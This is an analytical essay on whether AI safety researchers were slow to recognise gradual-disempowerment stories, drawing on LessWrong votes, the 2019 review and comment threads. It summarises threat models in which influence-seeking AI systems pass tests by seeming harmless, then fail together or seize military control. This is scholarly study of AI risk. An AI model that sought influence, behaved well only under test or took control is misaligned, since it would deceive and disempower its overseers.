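# Was the recognition of gradual AI failure stories really delayed?

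## The early stories and the forums where they appeared

Researchers of catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have described two broad ways people could lose control of their future. In a takeover story, one or more AI systems seize control in a short, decisive episode. In a gradual failure story, people lose influence step by step as machines do more of the work and make more of the decisions, without any single seizure of power.

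The best-known early gradual story is *What failure looks like*, which Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, posted on the web forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019. Almost six years later, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the name that many researchers now use to the loss of human influence in such stories. Some researchers say that the field neglected the early stories in the years between. Judging this claim requires knowing what the stories contain, because they differ more than their shared label suggests. It also helps to know how the forums that hosted several of them record readers' opinions.

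### The two parts of "What failure looks like"

Christiano described in two parts what he expected to happen if researchers failed at "intent alignment", which means building AI systems that try to do what people want. He contrasted this with what he considered the stereotype of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

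Part I is about measurement. A campaigner who wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice can try many tactics and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick signal shows whether her victory would lead to the society he wants. Christiano's other examples include reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing real control over resources. Machine learning, in which a program improves by adjusting itself to data, makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens an existing gap between the goals institutions can measure and the goals people actually have.

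People in the story try to harness this power using proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about, but over time improving the proxies no longer achieves their goals. Companies pursue profit, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors own shares in ever more profitable firms, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is having an effect on the world. For a while people notice these failures and patch them with better proxies and ad hoc restrictions. Then the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people leave that to trial and error too, guided by another measurable target.

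Christiano thought there might be no discrete point when most people agree that things have gone wrong. In his story, many people vaguely sense trouble, and populist movements demand reform without knowing quite what to reform. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree in good faith, because people really are getting richer for a time and the gradual loss of human control looks a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying. Humans end up with no real ability to steer their society, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper".

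Part II describes a different mechanism. Developers train a modern AI system by searching through an enormous number of possible behaviors and keeping whatever scores well. Some candidates might perform well only to gain influence. Training cannot distinguish these from candidates that pursue the intended goal, because both score well. Christiano did not claim to know how often this would happen. He worried because the intended goal is a narrow target and a wide range of goals would make influence worth seeking. But training changes a system gradually, so influence-seeking might first appear in a form too crude to score well. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would arise by default.

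At first, the influence-seeking systems are useful, earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. Tests offer limited protection because they reward systems for seeming harmless. Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems failed together, and the influence-seeking systems then gain nothing by continuing to cooperate. Christiano expected the breakdown to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, which worsens the original shock and causes more systems to fail. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", and it leaves powerful systems in place that people can probably no longer remove.

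Only Part I is plainly gradual. Part II builds up slowly, but its main version ends in sudden breakdown, and its final state is close to that of a takeover story. Christiano also added a quieter variant in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that it has no effect. A reader who admired the post in 2019 may have admired Part I, Part II or the pairing of the two, so the response to the whole post does not necessarily show how readers received its gradual half.

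Christiano qualified his story in two ways that also bear on the claim that it was neglected. He assumed a world that deploys AI fairly broadly, and said that if AI progress were fast enough, his expectations would move back towards the stereotype. A reader who expected very fast progress could therefore follow his reasoning and still set the story aside. He also wrote near the top, "None of the concerns in this post are novel," so the idea predates his March 2019 post. Kulveit and colleagues trace one strand of it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002.

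### Related accounts from 2019 to 2024

On 11 February 2019, about five weeks before Christiano's post, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made a related point in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They observed that analysts usually sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, which directs attention to the last person or machine in a chain of causes. They proposed adding a "structural" perspective for studying how a technology changes everyone's incentives. Their illustration was the European railway system before the First World War. Nobody misused the railways and the trains ran as intended, but on one prominent reading of the war's origins, their interlocking timetables pushed governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation. The essay's AI examples are nuclear deterrence, cyber conflict, monopoly, lost jobs and lost privacy. It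 describes the kind of cause that gradual failure stories rely on, but it does not tell such a story itself, because none of these examples is a permanent loss of human control.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, came much closer. Their research agenda, dated 11 June 2020, sets out 29 directions for technical work and introduces the term "prepotent" for AI technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of humans could stop. An entire economy can meet this definition. In one scenario, autonomous companies outcompete human institutions, move into mining, drilling and forestry, and learn to sustain themselves without people. Humans then have nothing left to bargain with, and the machine economy's resource use or waste makes the planet unlivable. In another, people grow physically or mentally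 weaker as machines do their work, until they mismanage the dangerous technologies they have inherited. Critch and Krueger offered these scenarios to show researchers where to start, without arguing that any of them was likely.

Two forum posts followed in 2021. Andrew Critch wrote about "multipolar" failure, failure in a world with many AI systems and institutions, none of them dominant. He introduced the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends towards the same result whichever people, firms or machines carry it out. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism (EA) Forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay, treats Critch's concept in a footnote as essentially the same as one of its own, so someone had connected these two lines of work before 2025.

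Christiano's contribution that year was "Another (outer) alignment failure story". In an outer alignment failure, training succeeds, but the objective that developers chose does not capture what people want. This is closely related to the measurement problem in Part I of his 2019 post. In December 2021 Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked Christiano what a bad outcome would look like. Nearly three years after the 2019 post, his default picture was still that the world would "gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that somehow nothing comes of them. This picture depended on people not resisting much. If they did resist, he expected something more like an outbreak of violent conflict.

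In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classified society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable for them. Their first category, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm for which no single creator is responsible, and it includes a story called the Production Web. In it, software that assists managers ends up replacing them. Automated firms undercut those that keep human staff and drive them out of business. Automated companies in materials, construction, freight and precision manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other, until together they need no input from anyone else. Goods get cheaper, and for some years most people live better. Auditors lose track of how the companies operate, and even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs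 and cannot switch them off. The story ends at best in a shutdown followed by decades of economic dislocation, and at worst in a war against the companies or human extinction.

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) made the contrast between fast and slow routes explicit in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, a preprint from January 2024 that *Philosophical Studies* later accepted. She distinguishes a "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes catastrophe, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, misinformation and surveillance slowly weaken the systems society depends on until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. The trigger can be modest if the earlier damage is bad enough. In the accumulative account, society's resilience fails, and machines need not end up holding power.

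Several of these writers were already complaining of neglect before 2025. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that much of the technical safety research had concentrated on one person or institution delegating to one AI system. Three years later Critch and Russell reported that most research papers on such risks still focused on the misalignment of a single advanced system, and Kasirzadeh wrote in 2024 that the usual discussion often neglects incremental routes. The complaint therefore did not originate with a new paper in 2025, but it is fairly weak evidence of neglect, because academic authors routinely introduce their work by pointing to a gap, and these authors had the same reason to do so.

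### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

The January 2025 paper has six authors, including David Krueger, who had co-written the 2020 research agenda. Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why large institutions serve people as well as they do. It is partly because people control them deliberately, through voting, consumer choice, strikes and so on, and partly because economies, cultures and states have always needed people to function. They think the second reason is underrated because nobody has ever seen a world where this wasn't so.

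Kulveit and colleagues then apply their argument to the economy, culture and the state. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of the economy and wages about 60% of national output, so the economy consists mainly of people making things for other people. If AI systems replace human labour, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and what workers want stops shaping what firms produce. The spread of harmful ideas in a culture has always been limited, because an idea that ruins the people who hold it has fewer people left to spread it. That limit weakens once machines can produce and spread ideas themselves. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue, and so depend less on taxing their citizens, as a present-day example of what happens when that need shrinks.

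Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy system to rescue a failing one moves the burden. If the state redistributed the profits of an automated economy, for instance, citizens who lived on its payments would lose their leverage as taxpayers, and the state would gain leverage over them. Meanwhile, firms could spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative" disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but matter less and less, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which people struggle to obtain even food, land and energy. They regard a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in itself and think it could plausibly lead to extinction.

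None of this requires an AI system to seek power. Christiano presented his two problems as the consequences of failing to make AI systems that try to do what people want. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that success at this would not be sufficient, because the loss of influence can go on while each system does exactly what its owner asks. Their account still overlaps with Part I. In both, competition pushes everyone along, prosperity hides the problem, and there is no obvious moment to stop. However, a researcher could have fully accepted the 2019 post and still thought that solving alignment would solve the problem.

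The authors acknowledged earlier work on the idea. In their related work section, they discuss Christiano's post, the two papers Critch co-wrote and Kasirzadeh's paper, and say that one of Critch and Russell's risk categories matches their own. In July 2025 they published the argument in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading venue in the field, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. A position paper argues for a view and need not report new experiments, so acceptance at ICML indicates that reviewers thought the case worth discussing, but not that they believed it.

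### Karma, curation and the annual review

Three connected websites matter here. LessWrong is a public forum that grew out of writing about rationality and now hosts much discussion of AI risk. The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for technical research. Its membership is restricted, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

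Readers on all three sites vote posts up or down, and the weighted sum of their votes is the post's karma. People's votes count for more if they have earned more karma from their own writing, and anyone can cast a "strong" vote that counts for more than an ordinary one. Each site has its own audience, so the same text can have quite different scores. For example, a survey on AI risk scenarios from June 2021, which links to *What failure looks like*, has 154 points on the EA Forum and 65 on LessWrong.

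Karma is a limited measure of how readers received a post. Voting never closes, so a 2019 post's score today includes votes from people who arrived after the 2025 paper. The number of active voters changes over the years, so raw scores from different years are hard to compare. Each post also gets one score for everything in it, so karma doesn't show whether voters preferred Part I or Part II.

LessWrong's moderators curate a small number of recent posts, featuring them on the front page and emailing them to subscribers. Curation is a sign that the moderators think highly of a post, but it also brings in readers, some of whom then vote. High karma and curation are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

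LessWrong's annual review is meant to correct for first impressions. Each year, members nominate posts that are at least a year old, review them and then vote. In the early rounds, each voter had a fixed number of points, and each additional vote for the same post used more points than the last, so voters had to decide how strongly they felt. They could also vote against a post that had aged badly. The review of posts from 2019, including Christiano's, ended with results on 1 February 2021. "Gradual Disempowerment" appeared almost four years later and could not have influenced the vote, which makes the result a more useful record of early opinion than a karma score read today.

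The forums also automatically list, under each post, the later posts and comments that link to it. These link-backs are dated, so they can show when people were discussing a text, though people may link to a text to agree with it, to criticize it or just to be polite. The Lawfare essay, the 2020 agenda and the papers of 2023 and 2024 first appeared outside the forums, and the nearest equivalent for them is the number of academic citations.

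## Stating the claim so that evidence can count against it

Jan Kulveit and David Krueger, who helped write the 2025 paper, have complained publicly that AI safety researchers resist this kind of argument. Neither quite claims that researchers overlooked the early stories, so this section starts with what they did say and then turns it into a testable claim.

### The complaints

In February 2025, within days of the paper's release, Kulveit posted an essay on LessWrong about a year and a half of conversations on its argument. He described thoughtful people who take other arguments about existential risk seriously but, in his experience, avoid engaging with this one. He called one pattern a "shell game", a term he borrowed from another forum writer. Someone hears that automation could strip people of economic power and answers that the state will redistribute the money. When Kulveit points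 out that the state may also stop needing its citizens, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will keep it in check. If culture is in doubt too, they look to the economy or the government for a solution. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but it always relies on a system other than the one under discussion to solve the hard part of the problem.

Kulveit called another pattern a "flinch". A listener follows the argument and doesn't quite disagree, but soon moves on to a more familiar risk or a technical detail of the economics. He suspected that incentives played a part, because careers, funding and professional networks in AI safety had formed around other views of the danger. He also guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking the problem seriously. He said that this account was subjective and that he had not agreed on it with his co-authors, though some of them had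 noticed similar patterns. He ended by saying he didn't know what was really going on.

Krueger made his complaint in a comment thread on the EA Forum, where Forethought, a new group researching how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, announced its launch in March 2025. A reader asked whether the group would work on plans to avoid gradual disempowerment. Someone from Forethought replied that this was in scope, but that they were less convinced of the value of such work, partly because people might foresee the problem and prevent it. Krueger answered that many people were not seeing it coming. He called the AI safety community "surprisingly unreceptive" and said that ignoring structural causes of risk had led it to make predictable mistakes, such as being too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competitiveness. In another, undated comment, he said he was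 still "deeply frustrated" by the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had criticised in 2019.

Similar remarks appear in scattered comments. In an undated answer listed in *All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*, Kulveit directed a questioner to several research groups, including one on the alignment of complex systems, and called LessWrong "an unfavorable environment for this line of thinking". A commenter under the forum version of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues lamented that discussion of such risks was scarce and poor.

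None of these people says that readers overlooked *What failure looks like*. Kulveit was describing how people received his own team's argument, and Krueger was describing a whole family of causes. One detail in Kulveit's essay even suggests that the 2019 post was well known. One of the flinches he lists is the response that he is only retelling "Paul's story" about influence-seeking systems, which a listener can only say if they know Christiano's post, or at least its second part.

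The timing also limits what the two complaints can show about the paper's effect. Kulveit was mostly describing conversations from before it came out. Krueger still found the problem neglected more than a month afterwards, but that was too early to tell whether the paper would change anything. Both also have an obvious interest in the answer. They have probably discussed the argument with more people than almost anyone else has, so their impressions are useful but can't show how other arguments fared with the same people, which would take records made by others.

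### Four meanings of recognition

One commenter under Kulveit's essay thought he was overcomplicating things. In the commenter's view, most people hear a short summary, think it is wrong and don't trust the writer enough to spend time on the details. The commenter had done the same, stopping after the executive summary. Kulveit replied that he had described a different situation. Most people ignore most arguments most of the time, he wrote, and he was interested in what people do when they engage with this one.

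So even the best-known complaint is not mainly about whether people had heard of the argument. "Recognition" covers at least four things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others:

- **Attention**: people read, link to and discuss a work, whether or not they agree with it.
- **Esteem**: people judge the work valuable, for example by voting for it or praising it in a review.
- **Acceptance**: people believe what it describes could well happen, as when specialists give the scenario a substantial probability.
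- **Uptake**: people act on it by providing money, hiring staff, starting research programmes or changing policy.

A work can easily have attention and esteem without agreement or action. A reader may vote for a post because it is clear and original while thinking its scenario unlikely. Even readers who agree may not act. Another commenter under Kulveit's essay admitted to strongly supporting many ideas and then never talking about them again, for lack of time. This commenter thought authors who blame dismissive critics are often mistaken about the obstacle, because an idea can convince its readers and still make no progress if none of them has time to work on it.

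People can also accept the arguments without having read a particular text. A technical alignment researcher commented on the essay that they had not read the 2025 paper but had heard similar arguments a few months earlier. They thought the arguments were important and did not know how to refute them. They still planned to continue working on technical alignment, where they had many ideas for what to do next. Counting citations would miss this person's view, and counting the people working on the problem would make it look as if they had rejected the arguments.

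The exchange at Forethought shows the same mixture within one organisation. The person who replied to the reader said there had been a lot of discussion of the paper when it came out, and a seminar with one of its authors, Raymond Douglas. They described two members of the team as pretty worried about such scenarios, but doubted that working on them was especially valuable. Attention at Forethought was high, acceptance was divided, and uptake was still an open question.

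Krueger's comment contains two of the four meanings. "Unreceptive" suggests that people hear the argument and do not accept it. But he also called the problem "currently neglected", a word effective altruists use more narrowly than most people do. They commonly compare problems by importance, tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and neglectedness (how few resources already go to the problem). Neglect in this sense is a lack of uptake, so a problem that everyone in the field has read about is still neglected if nobody works on it. Someone could therefore agree with Krueger and also think that the early stories were famous.

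### The text, the audience and the comparison

It also matters whether the claim concerns Christiano's whole post, its first part or the general idea of gradual failure. Writers disagree about how closely these match the 2025 paper. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an EA Forum essay, presents the paper as further support for Christiano's prediction that humanity could go out "with a whimper". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, on the Alignment Forum, likens Christiano's whimper to only one version of the threat, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power.

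A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues said that the difference between its story and the measurement story in Part I was important. The commenter doubted that people would lose control if each AI system did what its designers intended, and said that Christiano had argued along these lines in reply to an earlier post. If that is right, Christiano wrote the best-known early story of gradual failure but was sceptical of something close to the 2025 thesis. His readers could have admired his post and rejected the later argument for reasons he had given himself.

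The claim should be about the idea rather than Christiano's post, because the complaint is about a way of thinking that several writers expressed. The idea should be defined broadly enough to include any story in which people lose influence step by step, whether or not the AI systems are misaligned. Attention to the post is much easier to measure, but its votes and links don't separate its two parts, and they leave out everyone who met the idea through Critch and Krueger's agenda, the Production Web or Kasirzadeh's paper. If the post got many votes and links, that would count against the claim that researchers ignored Christiano, but it would be weaker evidence about how the idea was received.

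The audience matters because different groups may have reacted differently. Kulveit noted that the patterns he described seemed somewhat specific to the crowd over-represented on LessWrong, and that people elsewhere engaged with the argument in other ways. For example, one commenter said that a fairly senior employee of a large technology company, whose job now involved AI, had sent them a link to the paper's website with an alarmed message. Krueger's complaint was about the AI safety community, so AI safety researchers matter most here, and forum readers are the nearest group with a dated record going back to 2019. The question needs separate answers for machine-learning academics and for governments. A ministry that ignored gradual stories in 2021 may have ignored every story of AI catastrophe, which would tell us little about gradual ones.

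The claim also needs a comparison, because if most people ignore most arguments, a low count by itself shows nothing unusual. The obvious comparison is with the abrupt takeover scenarios "commonly discussed in AI safety", which Kulveit and colleagues contrast with their own concept in their conference paper. The takeover stories should come from the same years and, ideally, from writers of similar standing, since many people would have read a post by Christiano whatever it was about.

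These choices give a falsifiable claim: *between March 2019 and January 2025, AI safety researchers gave the idea of gradual failure less recognition than they gave comparable takeover stories, and the gap narrowed afterwards.* Attention, esteem, acceptance and uptake each need a separate test. If there was no gap before 2025, the early stories were not neglected relative to the takeover stories. If there was a gap and it has not narrowed, they are still neglected, and calling their recognition delayed would be misleading.

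### Three possible histories

The claim describes *late recognition*, in which researchers largely passed over the early stories until the 2025 paper drew attention to them. There are two main alternatives. Under *steady recognition*, researchers knew and valued the stories from the start and kept using them, and the 2025 paper added a name and a new argument to a familiar idea. Under *early recognition that faded and revived*, the stories were prominent for a year or two, dropped out of discussion and came back in 2025. In that case, someone who joined the field during the quiet years could sincerely remember the stories being neglected, even though a colleague who joined earlier remembered a well-known post.

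| | Votes | Yearly links and citations | Surveys of specialists | Funding and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Late recognition** | Weak early votes and a weak result in the first annual review, compared with takeover posts; many more votes after January 2025 | Few each year until 2024, then a sharp rise that includes the older texts | Gradual scenarios get clearly lower probabilities than takeover before 2025, and the gap then narrows | Almost no dedicated work before 2025, then new grants and posts |
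| **Steady recognition** | Strong early votes and a strong review result; later gradual stories also do well | A fairly constant share of all links to AI risk stories, with no unusual jump in 2025 | Similar probabilities for gradual and takeover scenarios before and after 2025 | Some dedicated work throughout, growing roughly with the field |
| **Early recognition that faded and revived** | Strong early votes and a strong review result; gradual stories from the middle years do worse | A peak soon after 2019, a trough, then a second rise in 2025 | Substantial probabilities early on, a dip, then a recovery | Early projects that lapse, followed by new ones from 2025 |

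Votes are best for testing whether recognition came late. If the 2019 post did well in the review that ended in February 2021, it would be hard to argue that LessWrong's members did not esteem it. That result would do little to show whether recognition lasted or faded, because people can stop using a post after it wins a review. Yearly links to the post are more useful for that, provided they are measured as a share of links to all AI risk stories. Otherwise, growth in the field could hide a decline in the post's recognition.

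Surveys are harder to use because detecting a dip and a recovery takes at least three of them, with much the same question. A single survey from before 2025 can show whether specialists took gradual scenarios seriously at the time. Answers also depend heavily on the wording. The commenter who complained about the poor discussion under the 2025 paper gave a probability of around 40% to something like gradual disempowerment, and roughly 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AI systems once precautions were in place. But the 40% also covered an extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. Someone who expects a small group of humans to use AI to seize power could therefore give a high figure while doubting that humanity as a whole will lose control.

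Funding is closest to what Krueger meant by neglect, but it is similarly hard to classify. Forethought said at its launch that it had money until about March 2026 and was looking for another $1–2 million. It considered gradual disempowerment in scope but did not list it among the research topics in its launch post. Counting Forethought's whole budget would greatly overstate uptake, but leaving it out entirely could miss work by the two team members who were worried about gradual disempowerment.

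The histories can also differ between the four meanings of recognition. Researchers might have esteemed the 2019 post from the start, accepted its scenario to about the same degree throughout, and only started to fund work on the problem in 2025. Recognition would then be "steady" for esteem and acceptance but "late" for uptake, and a single verdict on whether it was delayed would hide that difference.

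### How soon recognition should have come

Even a clear rise in 2025 would not by itself show a delay. Nearly six years passed between Christiano's post and the paper, but whether that is slow depends on how fast recognition should have come.

One way to judge delay is to compare how quickly similar ideas spread. If takeover stories from the same years usually took five or six years to attract funding, gradual stories that took as long were not delayed by comparison. Reading also takes time, and commenters on Kulveit's essay disagreed about how much. One said that the introduction to the 2025 paper takes no more than ten minutes to read and little effort to grasp. Another, who knew the authors and much of the related work, had spent 20 to 30 minutes trying to understand the paper and had not found it easy. Busy people who skip such a text might be using their time sensibly, even if this paper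 turns out to have been worth reading.

Krueger's complaint relies on a stricter standard. Calling the community's mistakes "predictable" implies that people already knew enough to avoid them, so researchers should have taken structural causes seriously as soon as someone set out the argument. Whether that is true depends on how good the argument was in 2019, which counting votes or links can't settle. A researcher who thought the argument was weak at the time, and changed their mind only when AI systems began to do much more human work, responded late by Krueger's standard but not by their own.

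A third standard is whether recognition came early enough for people to act. If preventing a gradual loss of influence takes decades of institutional reform, recognition in 2025 might be too late even if it came unusually fast. A slow response might have done little harm, though, if the important decisions are still some years away. Of the three standards, only the comparison with similar ideas can be checked against the forums' records without first deciding who was right about the risk.

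## Reading the votes, reviews and comments of the time

LessWrong's members ranked "What failure looks like" first among the posts of 2019, in a vote held almost four years before "Gradual Disempowerment" appeared. This vote is the strongest evidence that recognition was not delayed. How much it proves depends on what the voters admired, because the post tells two stories and only one of them is plainly gradual. Readers' comments and reviews from 2019 to 2021 give a fairly good idea of what the voters admired.

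### First place among the posts of 2019

*What failure looks like* did well from the beginning. Oliver Habryka, one of LessWrong's moderators, curated it soon after Christiano published it. He commented that he expected the post and its discussion to "function as a reference-work for quite a while". In July 2020 Ben Pace, another member of the site's team, condensed the post to half its length and the comments to less than a tenth of theirs. People who voted the following winter could therefore read this summary as well as the post itself.

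Arnold and Habryka (2021) announced the results in *2019 Review* on 1 February 2021. Eighty-eight people had voted on 116 posts. The moderators gave more weight to the 61 voters with over 1,000 karma, and Christiano's post came first in that group's ranking. "Risks from Learned Optimization" came second. It analyses how training can produce systems with goals of their own, the worry behind Part II.

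Habryka added that in both years of the review so far, the results had shown little correlation with the posts' karma. He called this an important sanity check, because a review that only reproduced the karma ranking would not have been worth the effort. Curation had given Christiano's post extra readers and probably extra karma. If karma was a poor guide to how other posts fared, this early advantage is less likely to explain why the post reached the top of the review, and the review counts as mostly separate evidence. But Habryka gave no figure for the correlation, and only nominated posts took part. Most of those already had a good reputation, and correlations usually look weaker within a group selected this way.

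Christiano's reputation doesn't explain the result either. The AI Alignment Forum's *Nominated Posts for the 2019 Review* includes another of his posts from that year, "The strategy-stealing assumption", which attracted more reviews than "What failure looks like" but did not reach the top 15. Daniel Kokotajlo's "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", probably the closest to a takeover argument on the list, also missed the top 15. This is a weak comparison, because Kokotajlo wrote an argument, not a story. The classic takeover stories were also several years old by then, so members could not vote for them. Still, nothing in the results suggests that voters preferred posts about takeover to posts about gradual failure.

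The electorate was small. Pace's *2018 Review* reports that only 59 of 430 eligible members, about one in seven, had voted a year earlier. The vote on the posts of 2019 drew 88 people, but they were still the ones who cared enough about LessWrong to spend hours rereading old posts. Some of them may also have voted tactically. One member wondered afterwards whether people might withhold points from a post they expected to succeed anyway, though this would have hurt an obvious favourite more than it helped. The result is good evidence about LessWrong's most committed readers, some of whom worked on AI safety, but much weaker evidence about researchers who didn't use the site.

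### What the reviewers praised

Only four people wrote down why they supported the post during the review. It received two nominations and two reviews, while "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", which came third, received five nominations and four reviews.

One of the post's two nominations came from Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher. He agreed with other commenters that the post had little concrete detail, but found its stories much more convincing than the usual ones, which he thought tend to describe a world that ignores the problem. He singled out Part II as a good abstract description of the kind of scenario he was trying to prevent. In 2019, he had written that he "somewhat" expected even Part I, the gradual half, to be solved by default. He thought Part I assumed that human reasoning would stay as weak as it is now, whereas people could plausibly use better AI systems to improve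 it.

Zack Davis, who made the other nomination, valued the post for showing how familiar risks might play out if AI had already changed society before the danger arrived. Earlier writers had mostly imagined a single system making itself superintelligent in a world much like today's. Davis read Part I as a dark counterpart to an optimistic essay Christiano had written in 2013, with the whole economy taking off and human values losing their influence over it. He had not understood Part II at first, but now took it to be the classic "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while weak and rebels once strong, except that here many systems across society do so piecemeal.

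One reviewer, orthonormal, recommended the post mainly as a contrast to the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about current methods, and didn't distinguish between the post's two parts. The other reviewer, niplav, preferred Part I and had cited the post many times, mostly to explain how attention-grabbing websites already behave like the systems in that part. Part II made niplav more sceptical because it seemed to need a lot of coordination between AI systems of differing ability.

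Shah favoured Part II, niplav favoured Part I, and the other two supported the post as a whole. Four people are too few to show how the other voters divided, but there is no sign that Part I was the reason the post came first. Davis and niplav both welcomed an alternative to the older picture of a single system suddenly improving itself, and niplav had found the post because several people were already recommending it as such an alternative. In both parts, AI spreads through an ordinary economy over some years, and many voters may have been rewarding that shared setting.

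People could also value the post without believing it. The forum had asked members to nominate posts they had found useful and important. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, returned to the post a year or more after it appeared to quote the good examples he remembered. On rereading, he found it "all very vague". He could not tell whether AI systems would need to control the military, or basic infrastructure, for the damage to be irreversible, and he came to think the scenario less likely. The passage he quoted describes the cascade of automation failures in Part II, so his reassessment is evidence that he grew more doubtful of the sudden half of the post, but not evidence of his view of the gradual half.

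### Early doubts about Part I

Readers did discuss the gradual half in 2019, but several of them had trouble seeing how it differed from what was already happening. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and rationality, asked whether Christiano was describing a future catastrophe or only current events. He thought that since well before machine learning, civilisation had been losing the ability to pursue anything it can't measure quickly, and that existing systems were making this much worse. His comment was one of the most popular under the post. Tobias Baumann, who researches risks of large-scale suffering, pointed out that organisations already chase whatever is easy to measure. He didn't see why powerful AI should make this worse, since a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure too. Christiano replied that machine learning mostly consists of trying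 many things and doing more of what works. He agreed that advanced AI need not be limited in this way, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong.

A reader who accepts these objections could easily admire Part I and do nothing about it. Someone who agrees with Mowshowitz has no particular reason to treat the problem as one for AI researchers, and someone who agrees with Baumann can expect better AI to help.

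In 2025 Mowshowitz welcomed the new paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and remarked that he had been trying to say a version of this for a while, "with little success". His remark supports the claim that recognition was delayed, and he had read Christiano's post at the time. But he was describing his own attempts to persuade people, and the response to his 2019 comment shows that the idea had an audience then.

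Kulveit, who later led the 2025 paper and became the most prominent critic of how the community received gradual disempowerment, also commented in 2019. Like many other readers of the earlier story, he found grounds for hope, offering "reasons for some careful optimism" about both parts. On Part I, he suggested that human values might be a complicated combination of easily measured goals and a detailed understanding of the world, in which case proxies could represent what people care about. He added that he didn't know whether this was so, and that proxies might stop matching values as systems grew.

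In the most popular comment, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, doubted that any single story could cover most of the risk. He listed five other possibilities, including persuasion powerful enough to make everyone effectively insane, and an economy whose AI systems merge until one of them can overpower humanity. The five also included the stereotype that Christiano had set aside, which Wei Dai still found quite plausible. In a later reply to Christiano, which drew far fewer votes, he feared that a vivid account of one danger would stick in readers' minds until they took it for the main or only thing to worry about. This fear looks odd beside the later complaints of neglect.

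### Vox and the missing robot armies

The news site Vox covered the post in 2019, and the coverage set off a long argument over whether Christiano's story was gradual at all. The article described the first scenario as human irrelevance, not exactly extinction, and the second as a danger from machines that are extremely good at influencing people. Some of these machines would still be giving advice after society had broken down.

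Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, thought Vox had misunderstood and that Christiano was partly to blame. In his comments under *What failure looks like*, he wrote that its phrasing "systematically misleads readers" into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. In Shulman's view, the systems in the story end up controlling or creating the military power that matters, then take everything from humanity, which can no longer fight back. He also thought the article had confused influence with social skill, when Christiano had meant something closer to evolution. Systems that tend to gain power and multiply will spread unless people weed them out, and sooner or later this brings them into conflict with humans.

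Christiano largely accepted this. He agreed that Vox had got "influence" wrong, said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant, and thought he should perhaps change the word. He found the article more accurate on Part I than on Part II, which he said "really is more like Terminator". He also acknowledged "a miscommunication about the end state" and called his phrase about lots of obvious destruction an understatement. But he didn't want to focus on robot armies. He expected humans to lose before machines could defeat a united humanity in open war, so a story about such a war would make unity look like a solution when it would only buy time.

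He also qualified Part I itself. If specifying goals were the only problem, he thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people. When control slipped away, videos of the world would still look fine, and seeing what was wrong would require understanding facts too complicated for humans. But he also expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before an explosion in technological progress, so the period Part I describes could be quite short. If machines had enclosed the sun to capture its energy by 2050, he wrote, it was not clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He called Part I misleading in that sense, most of all its last sentence, about humanity spreading through the stars. When Shulman pressed him, he agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps after about a year, depending on how early things had gone wrong.

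Christiano said he wrote the story this way because he was focusing on the last period when people could still do something. By the time machines are killing everyone, it is far too late, and he thought a sensible observer would blame the earlier moment when things got out of control. He also worried that stories about killer robots lead people to underestimate the problem, because preventing an AI system from killing people is one of the easier parts of giving it a good objective.

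Shulman doubted that the intermediate stage would last. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it at once to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulative social media. If people had already lost the power to do this, he thought they would go on to lose nearly everything. Neither scenario includes a long decline. Christiano moved closer to this view in a later remark that another reader copied under the post. He regarded catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and power-seeking as the main way the problem becomes permanent.

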